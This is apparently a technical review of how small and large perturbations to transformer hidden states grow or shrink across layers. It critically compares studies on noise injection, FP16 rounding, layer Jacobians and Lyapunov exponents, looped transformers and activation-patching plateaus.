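All three failures occurred in LLaMA-2-13B, where perplexity rose by up to 2.74 per cent. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell in six of the 28 combinations. The largest drop was also in LLaMA-2-13B, where accuracy fell from 47.44 to 39.24 per cent with Wanda and OWL.

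A control experiment suggests that r_l contains useful information. Replacing it with random numbers raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B with OWL to 36.72. But ATP, a competing method that prunes each layer somewhat more than the one before, reached 22.00 on the same model without measuring any perturbation. Much of r_l's benefit may therefore come from pruning later layers more heavily. The gains also don't show whether later layers dilute the errors or cancel them.

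### Rounding as a possible cause of growth

The unperturbed residual stream is the same in both tests, so dilution cannot explain why small and large noise behave differently. The absolute drift must have grown by different factors, possibly because of nonlinearity. Rounding is another possible cause, but this is an inference that Jing and colleagues do not test directly.

The pruning experiments use FP16, a 16-bit number format in which the gap between neighboring numbers is usually between 0.05 and 0.1 per cent of their value. Noise with a relative size of 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent, is several times smaller than this gap. In the example above, ordinary tokens would receive noise of about 0.035 per cent, which is still below the gap. If the injection tests also used FP16, the format could not represent much of this noise accurately.

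Whenever a layer adds its update to the residual stream, the computer rounds the result. Two runs that differ by much less than one gap usually round to the same number, but sometimes to neighboring numbers a full gap apart. These occasional jumps can raise the average drift. Suppose they add an independent difference of 0.03 per cent of the hidden state's length. Noise of 0.01 per cent becomes

√(0.01² + 0.03²) = 0.032 per cent,

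which is three times its original size. Noise of 1 per cent becomes 1.0005 per cent, a negligible change. The same rounding errors would thus make small noise grow from every injection layer and leave large noise almost unaffected.

Massive activations could make the problem worse. FP16 numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are 2 apart, so an entry of 2,622 can only change in steps of 2. In the example, the smaller noise has a total length of 0.31 across all 2,048 tokens. If the two runs rounded this one entry differently, the resulting drift would be more than six times the total length of the injected noise.

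*Chaos in reason* observed a rounding floor directly, also in FP16. Below a certain size, making the perturbation smaller no longer reduced the drift. The floor was at about 0.0005, which matches the gap between adjacent FP16 numbers from 0.5 to 1.

Rounding can also make a model look more expansive than it is. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) perturbed the embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B in 32-bit precision and found three regimes. The smallest perturbations had no effect on the final state. Slightly larger ones set off rounding errors that dominated the result, so growth was similar in all directions. Above that range, growth depended on the direction of the perturbation, as the Jacobian predicts.

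In one test, the measured growth factor was above 900, although the Jacobian allowed at most 615. When Islam and colleagues averaged over 100 runs with a little added noise, the estimate settled near 600. In BF16, a 16-bit format with coarser steps than FP16, the same three regimes appeared at larger perturbations.

Rounding errors add noise at every layer. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, compared 16-bit runs of five models with a 32-bit reference. The mean squared error of the hidden states grew exponentially with depth. Each layer added new errors, passed on those it received and picked up others from earlier tokens through attention.

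*TTrace* (2025), a study of how to detect bugs in distributed training, reports that relative rounding errors stay within a small multiple of the format's precision, even through 128 layers. This is compatible with the previous finding, despite seeming to contradict it, because rounding errors scale with the numbers being rounded. If the residual stream grows by 8 per cent per layer, a constant relative error produces a mean squared error that grows by about 17 per cent per layer.

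If rounding causes the growth seen with small noise, relative drift should climb from 0.01 per cent to a small multiple of the FP16 gap and then level off, and most of the growth should disappear in 32-bit precision. Jing and colleagues argue that the smooth transition from growth to absorption rules out numerical artifacts. But a rounding error of fixed size would also produce a smooth transition, because its share of the total drift declines gradually as the noise gets larger.

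If the inference is right, the network absorbs small perturbations as well as large ones. The curves for noise of 0.01 would then better show how it treats small perturbations, and the growth at 0.0001 would mostly reflect the number format. This would fit the proportional response that Luick found. Nonlinearity could still contribute to the growth at 0.0001, since noise across all tokens in a middle layer may behave differently from a change to a single embedding.

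### Moving states within a plane

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts used much larger perturbations. They recorded hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B before every attention and MLP step, which gives 64 states per text, then used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which these states vary most. They laid a grid over the plane spanned by these directions, typically with ten points on each side, and replaced the model's hidden state with the state at each grid point.

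They did this at layers 0, 7, 15, 23 and 31, using the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." The states moved back toward the unperturbed trajectory after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended far from it after replacements at layer 0. The results for layer 31 were worse still.

The failure at layer 31 is weak evidence about late layers. Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers, so a state displaced there has at most two layers in which to recover, compared with about 25 for a state displaced at layer 7. Even a network that corrected perturbations at the same rate in every layer would perform worst when perturbed at layer 31.

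The recovery from the displacement at layer 23, by contrast, is evidence for late-layer correction, because every layer that acts on this displacement is in roughly the last third of the network. The paper places the attractor-like behavior in the "lower layers", but its own tests show recovery at layers as late as 23.

This recovery is measured only in the two-dimensional projection. The replacement sets the other 4,094 dimensions to their average values, which erases most of what distinguished the original state. Two states can therefore look close in the projection and remain far apart in the other dimensions. To establish contraction, the distance across all 4,096 dimensions would have to fall below its value just after the replacement.

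Recovery can also draw on other tokens as well as the displaced token's own state, because attention can copy information from undisturbed tokens into the displaced state. Such repair depends on the context and would be much harder if noise had hit every token, as in the experiments of Jing and colleagues. Comparing recovery after disturbing one token with recovery after disturbing all of them would show how much the other tokens contribute.

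### Drift that spreads to other tokens

Attention can also copy a perturbation to other tokens. If updates to the perturbed token then cancel the original perturbation, a researcher who measures only that token would record contraction, even if the total perturbation across all tokens had grown.

Luick designed an experiment to measure this spread. When a sequence of tokens appears twice, many models predict the second copy by looking up what came next in the first, a behavior known as induction. Perturbing a token in the first copy should therefore affect the position in the second copy where the model predicts that token. Luick found a strong response at exactly this position, 63 tokens after the perturbation.

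In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the drift at this position built up gradually, with noticeable jumps caused by attention in layers 6 and 22. It then rose sharply in the last two layers, mostly because of the MLPs. This last increase appeared in absolute drift but not in cosine distance. The simplest explanation is that the hidden state also grew, so the larger drift barely changed the angle.

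In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) show that a perturbation can seem to fade and still influence the model's answer. To compute "concept vectors" for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they took the hidden states for a concept such as "origami" or "betrayal" and subtracted those for baseline words or contrasting sentences. They then added one of these vectors to the tokens of one sentence and compared the hidden states with those of an unaltered run.

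Cosine similarity between the two runs returned toward 1 over the following layers. The component of the drift along the concept vector decayed exponentially. Hahami and colleagues take both as evidence that the network actively weakens perturbations.

Dilution alone could explain the rise in cosine similarity, but not the decay along the concept vector, because that measurement isn't divided by the length of the hidden state. The updates in the perturbed run must have opposed the vector. But the total drift may not have fallen. For example, if the drift along the vector drops from 6 to 2 while the layers add 7 at right angles to it, the total grows from 6 to about 7.3.

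The researchers also asked the model which of ten sentences contained an "injected thought". When they injected at layer 2 with a strength of 5, the model chose the right sentence in 88 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Accuracy was 76 per cent at layer 3 with the same strength. For injections at layers 11 to 20, it was no better than chance.

A yes-or-no question would have been misleading. Injections at layer 0 made the model much more likely to report a thought, but they also made it more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. At the highest strength, the score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 for the question about thoughts and by 3.22 for the unrelated questions. Having the model choose between ten sentences avoids this problem because a general tendency to say "yes" does not favor any of them.

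Attention explains how the information survives. After an injection at layer 2, the last token's attention shifted most strongly toward the disturbed sentence in all 32 heads of layer 3. The answer then formed gradually at that token. In a test with five sentences, Hahami and colleagues applied the unembedding to intermediate hidden states and read off the right answer in 28 per cent of trials at layer 4, 60 per cent at layer 12 and 72 per cent at layer 20. The perturbation along the original direction was fading over many of these layers.

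*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) finds a sharper transition with a different method. It clusters the hidden states at the last token and checks whether the clusters match the injection positions. In every model tested, the match improves abruptly between two adjacent layers.

The effect also occurs with disturbances that carry no meaning. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tests whether models can locate random noise, or dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all models located it correctly in at least about 80 per cent of cases, and most made no errors. Later layers therefore do not simply discard random noise.

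Hahami and colleagues argue that late injections fail because too few layers remain to turn the signal into an answer and because the network weakens the signal before it can have an effect. A third cause is their design, which uses the same set of absolute strengths at every layer. Hidden states grow with depth, so the late injections were weaker relative to them. Scaling each injection to the length of the hidden state would remove this difference.

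### Where the results conflict

Differences in the number of remaining layers, the choice of token and the measure of distance explain several contrasts between these studies. For instance, drift can fall over the last layers of another model even though Llama 3.1 8B recovers poorly at layer 31. Drift can also fall at a disturbed sentence even though the model can locate that sentence.

Results for small perturbations in late layers conflict. In *Chaos in reason*, their absolute drift falls toward the end of the network. In the tests by Jing and colleagues, small noise from layer 24 of LLaMA-2-7B keeps growing in relative terms until the last layer. Unless the sequence norm shrinks, absolute drift must be growing there too, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the conflict. Rounding or a difference between the models could explain the growth. The removal of the massive activations in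 layer 31 could add a jump at the end, but not a steady rise from layer 24 onward.

The two studies that measured absolute drift also found opposite changes in the last layers. *Chaos in reason* found that drift falls in the DeepSeek and Phi-4 models, while Luick found that it rises sharply in the last two layers of Gemma-2-2B. *Chaos in reason* disturbed a single token in ordinary prompts, whereas Luick measured drift 63 tokens after the perturbation, in texts made of random tokens. The last layers might remove drift at the disturbed token and amplify it at tokens whose predictions depend on that token. Alternatively, they might behave differently in Gemma. Telling these explanations apart would require recording absolute drift at both kinds of token in the same model, on the same text and in 32-bit precision.

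## Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents across depth

A noise experiment tracks one perturbation at a time, while a layer's Jacobian describes the layer's effect on every very small perturbation, including which directions the layer shrinks or stretches. However, published studies summarize this information in different ways, and their conclusions about late layers range from contraction to chaos.

### Gains, products and exponents

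For a small perturbation δ, a layer acts almost like multiplication by a matrix:

F_l(h + δ) − F_l(h) ≈ J_l δ, where J_l = I + ∂f_l/∂h.

The singular value decomposition of this matrix gives d perpendicular input directions, which the matrix maps to d perpendicular output directions. The matrix scales each input direction by a factor σ_i, called its gain or singular value. A layer contracts every small perturbation only if its largest gain, σ_max, is below one.

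For random noise, the average gain matters more than the largest. If δ points in a random direction, the growth factor r satisfies

average of r² = (σ_1² + … + σ_d²) / d = ‖J‖_F² / d,

where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm.

To follow a small perturbation through several layers, a researcher multiplies their Jacobians, taking each one at the hidden state that the unperturbed run reaches:

T = J_b ⋯ J_{a+1} J_a.

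The finite-time Lyapunov exponent over these K layers is

Λ = (1/K) ln σ_max(T).

An exponent of 0.1 means the most stretched direction grows by an average of 10.5 per cent per layer, or about 25-fold over 32 layers. Each of the other singular values of T has its own exponent. In the textbook definition K goes to infinity, but Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that this limit does not exist in a network with finitely many layers. The exponent therefore depends on which first and last layers the researcher chooses.

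A positive Λ means at least one direction grows, but typical noise may still shrink. Suppose ten layers together stretch one of 4,096 directions tenfold and halve all the others. The exponent is 0.23, but random noise shrinks to about 52 per cent of its original length.

### Why eigenvalues can mislead

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it preserves. The sizes of a symmetric matrix's eigenvalues equal its gains, but in a non-normal matrix, whose eigenvectors are not at right angles, the largest gain can be far larger than any eigenvalue. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5) has two eigenvalues of 0.5, yet it turns the vector (0, 1) into (4, 0.5), which is about four times as long.

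The growth is temporary if the same matrix acts repeatedly. The largest gains of A through A⁶ are 4.06, 4.02, 3.01, 2.00, 1.25 and 0.75, so six steps are needed before every perturbation is shorter than it began. The exponent Λ falls from 1.40 after one step to −0.05 after six. It approaches ln 0.5 = −0.69 slowly and is still −0.52 after 32 steps.

Each layer of a transformer has a different matrix, so perturbations may never decay, even if the eigenvalues at every layer are below one in magnitude. Suppose every second step uses the transpose of A, which has the 4 in the opposite corner. All eigenvalues are still 0.5, but each pair of steps now multiplies some perturbations by about 16.5, so they keep growing.

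### Estimating the largest gain

For one token of Llama 3.1 8B, a layer's Jacobian has about 17 million entries, which fit easily in memory. For a text of 100 tokens, the Jacobian must also describe how each token affects the others, and it has 168 billion entries. A method called power iteration finds the largest gain without building the matrix:

1. Choose a random vector v of length one, with an entry for every dimension of every token.
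2. Compute u = Jv by forward-mode automatic differentiation, which carries a small change through the layer's calculations.
3. Compute w = Jᵀu by backpropagation, the procedure that also provides the gradients for training.
4. Rescale w to length one, use it as the new v, and repeat until the length of Jv settles. This length is the estimate of σ_max.

Each round multiplies the part of v along input direction i by σ_i², so the direction with the largest gain comes to dominate. If the second-largest gain is 90 per cent of the largest, its direction loses 19 per cent of its relative weight per round. *Chaos in reason* uses 50 rounds, which would leave less than 0.003 per cent of the original relative weight.

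The average gain is even easier to estimate. A researcher computes Tz for several random unit vectors z and averages the squared lengths of the results.

### The gains of attention and the MLP

In the DeepSeek model that *Chaos in reason* examines, the MLP's largest gain is above one at every layer. Its mean squared gain is also above one, except in the first few layers. Both gains rise toward the end of the network, as does the size of the activations inside the MLP. A formula combining that size with the norms of the weight matrices closely reproduces the mean squared gain at most depths.

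A perturbation changes the output of attention in two ways. With the attention weights held fixed, attention mixes the perturbed vectors of different tokens. The perturbation also shifts the weights, which changes how much each token contributes to the output. This shift would disappear if every head put all its weight on a single token, but the paper finds the entropy of the weights at 40 to 80 per cent of its maximum, so a perturbation can still shift them.

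Measured over the whole sequence, attention's largest gain exceeds one at every layer and grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. The paper links this growth to the nonlinear coupling between tokens, but copying alone could produce it. If 100 tokens all copy from the first one, a perturbation of length 1 in that token becomes 100 perturbations of length 1, whose combined length is 10.

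These gains belong to attention and the MLP alone, without the normalization in front of them or the skip path around them. Let M be the Jacobian of one half-layer's update, including the normalization. For random noise in the residual stream,

average of r² = 1 + 2 tr(M)/d + ‖M‖_F²/d.

The trace tr(M), the sum of the diagonal entries, shows whether the update reinforces or opposes a perturbation on average. If an MLP has a mean squared gain of 4 and the normalization divides perturbations by 10, the last term is 4/10² = 0.04. Noise then grows by about 2 per cent if the trace is zero. If tr(M)/d is −0.05, the average of r² is 0.94 and noise shrinks by about 3 per cent.

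The MLP's own gain enters only the last term, so we cannot tell from it which of these cases applies. The MLPs can therefore be most expansive near the end of the network, as the paper finds, even though the absolute drift from a small perturbation falls there.

### Exact Jacobians of three models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts computed the full Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They took the hidden state of the last token from 1,000 passages of WikiText-2 and differentiated each layer in 32-bit precision. For OLMo they also analyzed the untrained network and an intermediate checkpoint, which helps separate the effects of training from the effects of architecture.

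Llama's 32 layers fall into three ranges. In layers 0 to 4, the Jacobians are strongly non-normal, and their largest gain is about a million times their smallest. In layers 5 to 19, this ratio drops to between 100 and 1,000, and only 17 to 30 per cent of the eigenvalues have a magnitude above one. In layers 20 to 31, the eigenvalues spread out again and the ratio rises to between 100,000 and a million. The other two models show similar patterns.

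By this measure, the middle layers contract most and the late layers expand again. But the middle layers are non-normal, so they can stretch some perturbations even though most of their eigenvalues are below one. The count of expanding eigenvalues also gives 1.001 and 10 equal weight. The ratio rises in the late layers because the smallest gain falls sharply from the middle to the end of each trained model, while the largest stays fairly stable. Late layers therefore almost erase perturbations in some directions.

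Late Jacobians are also nearly symmetric. Fernando and Guitchounts measure this with "self-alignment", the overlap between the 64 input directions with the largest gains and the matching output directions. Self-alignment is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for random directions. In Llama, it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29.

The skip path explains most of this rise. Subtracting the identity matrix from J leaves a remainder whose self-alignment stays below about 0.20 at every depth. The remainder's Frobenius norm falls from 96 to 52 per cent of J's, so the symmetric identity matrix makes up more of the total in late layers. The paper says that the subtraction rules out the skip path as the cause, but then contradicts this by attributing the symmetry to the growing dominance of the identity, which its numbers support.

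The late layers of the untrained OLMo network have an average self-alignment of 0.98, compared with 0.86 after training, so training did not produce their near-symmetry. Near-symmetry also does not imply stability, since a matrix that doubles every vector is perfectly symmetric but amplifies perturbations.

Late layers also respond more strongly than one might expect from the term "near-symmetric". If the remainder has a trace close to zero, a share of 52 per cent means that the layer's response to random noise is about 0.6 times the length of the noise, which could be enough to contract or expand the noise considerably.

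About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues in every model come in complex pairs, which describe a rotation combined with a change of length. A random matrix of this size would have about 99 per cent complex eigenvalues, so the figure alone is not a sign of learned structure, although the paper presents it as evidence that layers route information through rotations.

#### One token and an average matrix

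Two choices limit what we can infer from these Jacobians about a running model. The first is that each layer processes a single token in isolation. Attention then puts all its weight on that token, so a perturbation cannot change the attention weights, and unperturbed tokens cannot help reduce its effect.

The other caveat is that the eigenvalues and the self-alignment come from the average Jacobian over all 1,000 passages. Ostrow and colleagues show in four open models that an average Jacobian's singular values can differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians. For example, quarter-turns to the left and to the right both preserve length, but their average is the zero matrix. The average may look closer to the identity, and so more symmetric, than the Jacobian for any actual text, as with the averaged Jacobians of LLaMA2-7B.

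### Funnelling without contraction

Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of all layers and computed the effective rank of the product:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j².

Here p_i is direction i's share of the total squared gain. If n directions have equal gains and all others have none, the effective rank is n.

The effective rank of the full product is 6.7 out of a possible 4,096 for Llama and 5.9 out of 2,560 for Gemma. For OLMo, it falls from about 326 before training to about 42 afterward, so training causes much of the narrowing. The calculation keeps only the 512 largest singular values for the Llama and OLMo products, so 326 is probably too low.

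To find the cause, the researchers used the Schur decomposition, which writes each Jacobian as

J = Q (D + N) Q*.

Q preserves lengths, D is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and N, the non-normal part, has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. In the example matrix A, the only nonzero entry of N is 4, and without it A would halve every vector.

Removing N from every layer raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4 in Llama, from 5.9 to 39.3 in Gemma and from 55.5 to 314 in OLMo, but made little difference in the untrained OLMo network. (The OLMo baseline of 55.5 differs from the earlier figure of 42 because it comes from a separate calculation.) Doubling N in Llama lowered the effective rank to 2.5. Replacing N with random matrices of the same total size raised Llama's effective rank to 216, so the structure of N matters as well as its size.

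The paper concludes that removing non-normality largely eliminates the bottleneck. But an effective rank of 45 is only about 1 per cent of Llama's dimensions, so the eigenvalues must also produce considerable narrowing. The test also removes N from a product of average Jacobians rather than from the model, so it does not show how the model would behave without N.

A low effective rank does not imply contraction, because it depends only on the ratios between gains. A stack of layers that stretches seven directions a thousandfold and leaves the other 4,089 unchanged has an effective rank of about 7, but it shrinks nothing, and random noise grows about 41-fold. A second stack that preserves seven directions and shrinks the others a thousandfold has the same effective rank, but reduces random noise to about 4 per cent of its original length.

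The trained models resemble the amplifying case in that scaling N up increases the Frobenius norm of the full product by several orders of magnitude. The structure that narrows perturbations into a few directions therefore also amplifies them.

Funnelling affects how to interpret noise experiments. Noise added at an early layer is no longer random when it reaches the late layers, because the layers in between have concentrated it in a few directions. Whether it then grows or shrinks depends on how the late layers treat those directions. In Llama, a layer's most amplified output directions overlap with the next layer's most sensitive input directions no more than chance would predict. A late layer can therefore have a large maximum gain and still shrink the noise that reaches it.

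### How training changes the largest gains

Farid followed the largest gains through the training of two small models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12. Each Jacobian covers the whole residual stream of a 16-token text, so it includes the effects of tokens on each other. Farid estimated the gains by power iteration, averaged over eight prompts, and subtracted the growth of the stream:

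relative exponent = ln σ_max − ln(‖h(l+1)‖ / ‖h(l)‖).

Farid also computed Λ for the whole network and a "coherence", which is ln σ_max for the whole network divided by the sum of ln σ_max over its layers. Coherence is 1 if the direction that each layer stretches most is the one the next layer is most sensitive to.

| | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
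|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent of a layer | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Λ for the whole network | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Before training, the relative exponent falls with depth, from 1.20 to 0.53 in the smaller model. Training raises it in every layer, including the last. A value of 2.32 means a layer stretches its most sensitive direction about ten times as much as the stream grows.

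The exponent for the whole network rises much less, because the layers' stretched directions line up less well. Pythia-160M as a whole stretches its most sensitive direction about 1,000-fold. If the layers' stretched directions lined up perfectly, the factor would exceed 10¹³.

For the two models, these results rule out the strongest version of late-layer stability, in which a late layer shrinks every perturbation. They don't show what happens to typical noise, because σ_max describes only the most sensitive of thousands of directions. Fernando and Guitchounts also found a different trend in alignment. In OLMo, the overlap between the leading directions of neighboring layers rose during training from chance to about twice chance. Their measure compares 64 directions and ignores how strongly each is stretched, so the two results may be compatible.

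### Scoring each entry separately

Li and colleagues define a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" for a perturbation that enters at layer m and reaches layer n:

λ = (1/(n − m)) ln(‖δ_n‖ / ‖δ_m‖), in the limit of a very small δ_m.

This is a finite-time Lyapunov exponent for one chosen perturbation, but their experiment did not measure it. They changed one entry of one token's vector at layers 10, 20, 30 and 39 of the 40-layer Qwen model, either by 0.01 or by 1 per cent of its value. They then classed each entry of the next layer's output as divergent if it changed by more than the original entry had, and as convergent otherwise.

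For the example sentence "Cats are animals", most entries converged in shallow layers, while divergence was pronounced in deep layers. The paper infers that shallow layers extract stable features and deep layers contain chaotic regions.

The experiment provides some evidence that deep layers expand perturbations, but almost none that shallow layers contract them. One divergent entry is enough to show that the perturbation grew, since a vector is at least as long as its largest entry. But a perturbation can also grow when every entry is convergent. If each of the token's 5,120 entries changes by a tenth of the original amount, they all count as convergent, yet the perturbation has grown sevenfold.

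Rounding could account for part of the divergence, because it gets coarser as the residual stream grows. In BF16, neighboring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, about six times the fixed change of 0.01. If the model ran in this format, a rounding difference in one large entry would be enough to label it divergent. Repeating the test in 32-bit precision, with many random directions instead of single entries, would show how much of the pattern remains.

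### One layer, several verdicts

A hypothetical layer illustrates how much a judgement of stability can depend on the definition used. Suppose the layer has 4,096 dimensions and a symmetric Jacobian that stretches one direction threefold and all others by 4 per cent. The direction stretched threefold is spread evenly over the entries of the hidden state, and the unperturbed hidden state grows by 8 per cent.

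| Measure | Result | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | 3.00 | Strong expansion |
| Largest gain, divided by growth of the stream | 2.78 | Strong expansion |
| Average gain for random noise | 1.04 | Slight expansion |
| Average gain, divided by growth of the stream | 0.96 | Slight contraction |
| Separate scores for each entry after changing one | 4,095 of 4,096 convergent | Almost complete convergence |

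This layer expands every perturbation, yet two of the five measures suggest contraction. With slightly different numbers, the largest gain would suggest expansion even though the layer shrinks almost every perturbation.

Many of the studies' seemingly conflicting results are compatible. Every layer can have a large maximum gain, as Farid finds, while absolute drift falls over the last layers, as *Chaos in reason* reports. The eigenvalue pattern in Llama is compatible with either growth or shrinkage in both the middle and the late layers. A more direct test would compute the product of Jacobians over the last third of a network, with the full text as context, and apply it both to random noise and to the drift that arrives from earlier layers.

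### Models that repeat the same layers

Looped transformers apply the same group of layers several times, so the usual concepts of dynamical systems fit them better. A state that the loop returns unchanged is a fixed point, and nearby states eventually converge to it if all eigenvalues of the loop's Jacobian there have magnitudes below one. The number of loops can also increase after training, so a long-run Lyapunov exponent can at least be defined.

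Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied looped attention models, mainly on Sudoku puzzles. Their main model normalizes the state itself after every loop, unlike a pre-norm transformer. They prove that the loop's largest gain is at most

(γ_max / R) · (1 + η ‖J_attn‖),

where γ_max is the largest learned scale, R is a lower bound on the length of each token's vector before normalization, η is the step size and ‖J_attn‖ is attention's largest gain. Longer vectors therefore tighten the limit on how much a perturbation can grow.

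In their experiments, normalization lowered the Lyapunov exponents to near zero. Only models with exponents near zero reached high accuracy, and the best had exponents of about 0.1. At that value, a small perturbation grows about fivefold over the 16 loops used in training. Models designed to move steadily toward a fixed point had negative exponents and lower accuracy.

A penalty that encouraged such convergence reduced accuracy, while a penalty that pushed the largest singular values of the weight matrices toward 1 improved it. These models can therefore perform well without contraction, and strong contraction may reduce performance. The models have no MLP, causal mask or positional encoding, so the result may not carry over to language models.

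*Rectified Looped Transformer* studies a language model that repeats three layers eight times. A standard looped model feeds the output F(x) directly back as the next input. The proposed model moves only part of the way:

next input = (1 − η)x + ηF(x), where η = 1 / (number of loops left, including the current one).

If F stretches distances by at most a factor L, one loop stretches them by at most 1 − η + ηL. For L = 2 and eight loops, these factors multiply to 9, compared with 2⁸ = 256 for the standard model. With K loops, the bound grows in proportion to K^(L−1) instead of L^K. Both bounds cover only the worst case, and neither implies that perturbations shrink.

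The paper also proves that if F never increases distances, has a fixed point and is the same in every loop, the distance between x and F(x) falls at least as fast as a constant divided by √(ln K). Going from 8 to 64 loops lowers this bound by only 29 per cent. The trained model does not strictly meet the conditions. Its layers also receive the current loop's position as an input, so even this looped model can apply a slightly different map each time.

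### Larger perturbations

Jacobians describe perturbations so small that the layer's response is proportional to them. For a larger perturbation, the exact change is

F(h + δ) − F(h) = J_avg δ,

where J_avg is the average of the Jacobians along the straight line from h to h + δ. If every Jacobian on this line has a largest gain below some number less than one, the layer contracts the whole perturbation. A small gain at h alone does not guarantee this, because the Jacobian may be quite different further along the line.

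The function F(x) = 2 tanh(x) is a simple example in one dimension. It almost doubles a small perturbation around zero, but it maps 0 and 3 to 0 and 1.99, which shrinks the distance between them by a third. A Lyapunov exponent measured at zero would show expansion, while an experiment with large noise would show contraction.

In a transformer, normalization adds a limit that no Jacobian at a single point reveals. Attention and the MLP read vectors of a fixed length, so a layer's update can't exceed some maximum length B, however large the perturbation. The updates in two runs can then differ by at most 2B, which means that

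1 − 2B/‖δ‖ ≤ r ≤ 1 + 2B/‖δ‖.

If no update is longer than 5, a layer can lengthen or shorten a perturbation of length 100 by at most 10 per cent. Even a layer that strongly amplifies tiny perturbations therefore barely changes the length of very large ones, so it cannot correct them quickly.

Replacing a hidden state with one from another text often produces a perturbation too large for the linear approximation. Two unrelated vectors of length 20 are about 28 apart, so the perturbation is longer than the hidden state. Measuring its effect requires running the remaining layers.

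## Patching activations and measuring the change in output

In activation patching, a researcher replaces a hidden state, wholly or partly, with one from another run and measures the change in the output. In many models, the output barely changes when the replacement is small, then changes abruptly as the replacement grows. This could happen if later layers move the state back toward its original value when the change is small enough. Researchers call the ranges where the output barely changes activation plateaus, or stable regions. Plateaus alone don't show that the distance between the original and patched states shrinks, or in which layers it does.

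### Interpolating between two prompts

The cleanest version of the experiment uses two prompts that differ only in their last token. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in". The model's top predictions are "quiet" for the first and "a" for the second. The procedure is as follows:

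1. Run both prompts and record the last token's hidden state after the first layer. Call these states A and B.
2. Run the first prompt again, but replace A with the mixture A + α(B − A), where α lies between 0 and 1.
3. Let the remaining layers run and record the last token's final hidden state, F(A + α(B − A)).
4. Compute the distance d(α) = ‖F(A + α(B − A)) − F(A)‖.
5. Repeat for 50 evenly spaced values of α and plot d(α)/d(1).

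All earlier tokens are the same in both prompts, so α = 1 reproduces the second prompt's run exactly.

For dissimilar prompts, Janiak and colleagues found that the curve was flat, rose sharply and then flattened again. If the remaining layers acted as a linear map, it would be a straight diagonal. The slope shows how sensitive the output is to a change in α. Suppose the curve reaches 5 per cent at α = 0.4 and 95 per cent at α = 0.6. Its average slope is 0.125 up to α = 0.4 and 4.5 between 0.4 and 0.6, so the same small step changes the output 36 times as much, on average, during the sharp rise as on the first flat stretch. For similar prompts, such as two that end in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to straight. Janiak and colleagues infer that such pairs share one stable region.

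Dividing by d(1) removes the absolute scale. Suppose A and B are 10 apart, and the final states F(A) and F(B) are 200 apart. At α = 0.4 the patched state has moved by 4. If the plotted value there is 5 per cent, the final state has moved by 10, which is 2.5 times as far, even though the plot shows a plateau. A plateau therefore means that sensitivity is low compared with the rest of the path, which is a weaker claim than contraction.

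### The error-correction hypothesis

The experiments grew out of the theory that a model represents each feature (a property of the text, such as its language) as a direction in its hidden states. The model may store more features than those states have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so each active feature produces small false readings along others. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) starts from the idea that a network computing with such features needs to suppress this interference to keep it from growing uncontrollably.

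They worked with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. They supposed that roughly 100 of some 20,000 features are active at a time. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036. If 100 features are active at strength 1, the false reading along an inactive feature is typically √100 × 0.036 = 0.36. A neuron that responds only above 0.7 would ignore most of these false readings and still detect an active feature.

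A random perturbation of length 5 adds only about 0.18 to a typical reading, because it spreads over all features. One of the same length along a single feature adds the full 5 to that feature's reading and easily crosses the threshold. So the theory predicts a plateau around each real hidden state, and a shorter plateau in the direction of a feature.

To test the first prediction, Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed the hidden state after the first layer at the last token of ten-token texts. They started from either a real hidden state or a random vector drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real states. They then rotated it toward a random target and measured the KL divergence between the original and new next-token probabilities. The divergence barely changed for real states until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, but rose immediately for random vectors.

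Lawrence, a commenter on the post, offered a simpler explanation that doesn't require superposition. Similar texts usually require similar predictions, so an accurate model has to be insensitive to small variations around the states that real texts produce, but it doesn't have to be consistent around states that never occur. Heimersheim agreed that the results do not test superposition, but replied that the argument doesn't explain how the model achieves this insensitivity.

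### Training, size and depth

Janiak and colleagues extended the experiment to OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. They took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and summarized each curve by its steepest slope. (With unrelated passages, α = 1 no longer reproduces the second run, because the patched state sits in the first passage's context.)

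Randomly initialized models produced nearly straight curves. The curves became steeper during training, and the steepening leveled off earlier in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one. The architecture alone therefore does not produce plateaus, which distinguishes them from dilution.

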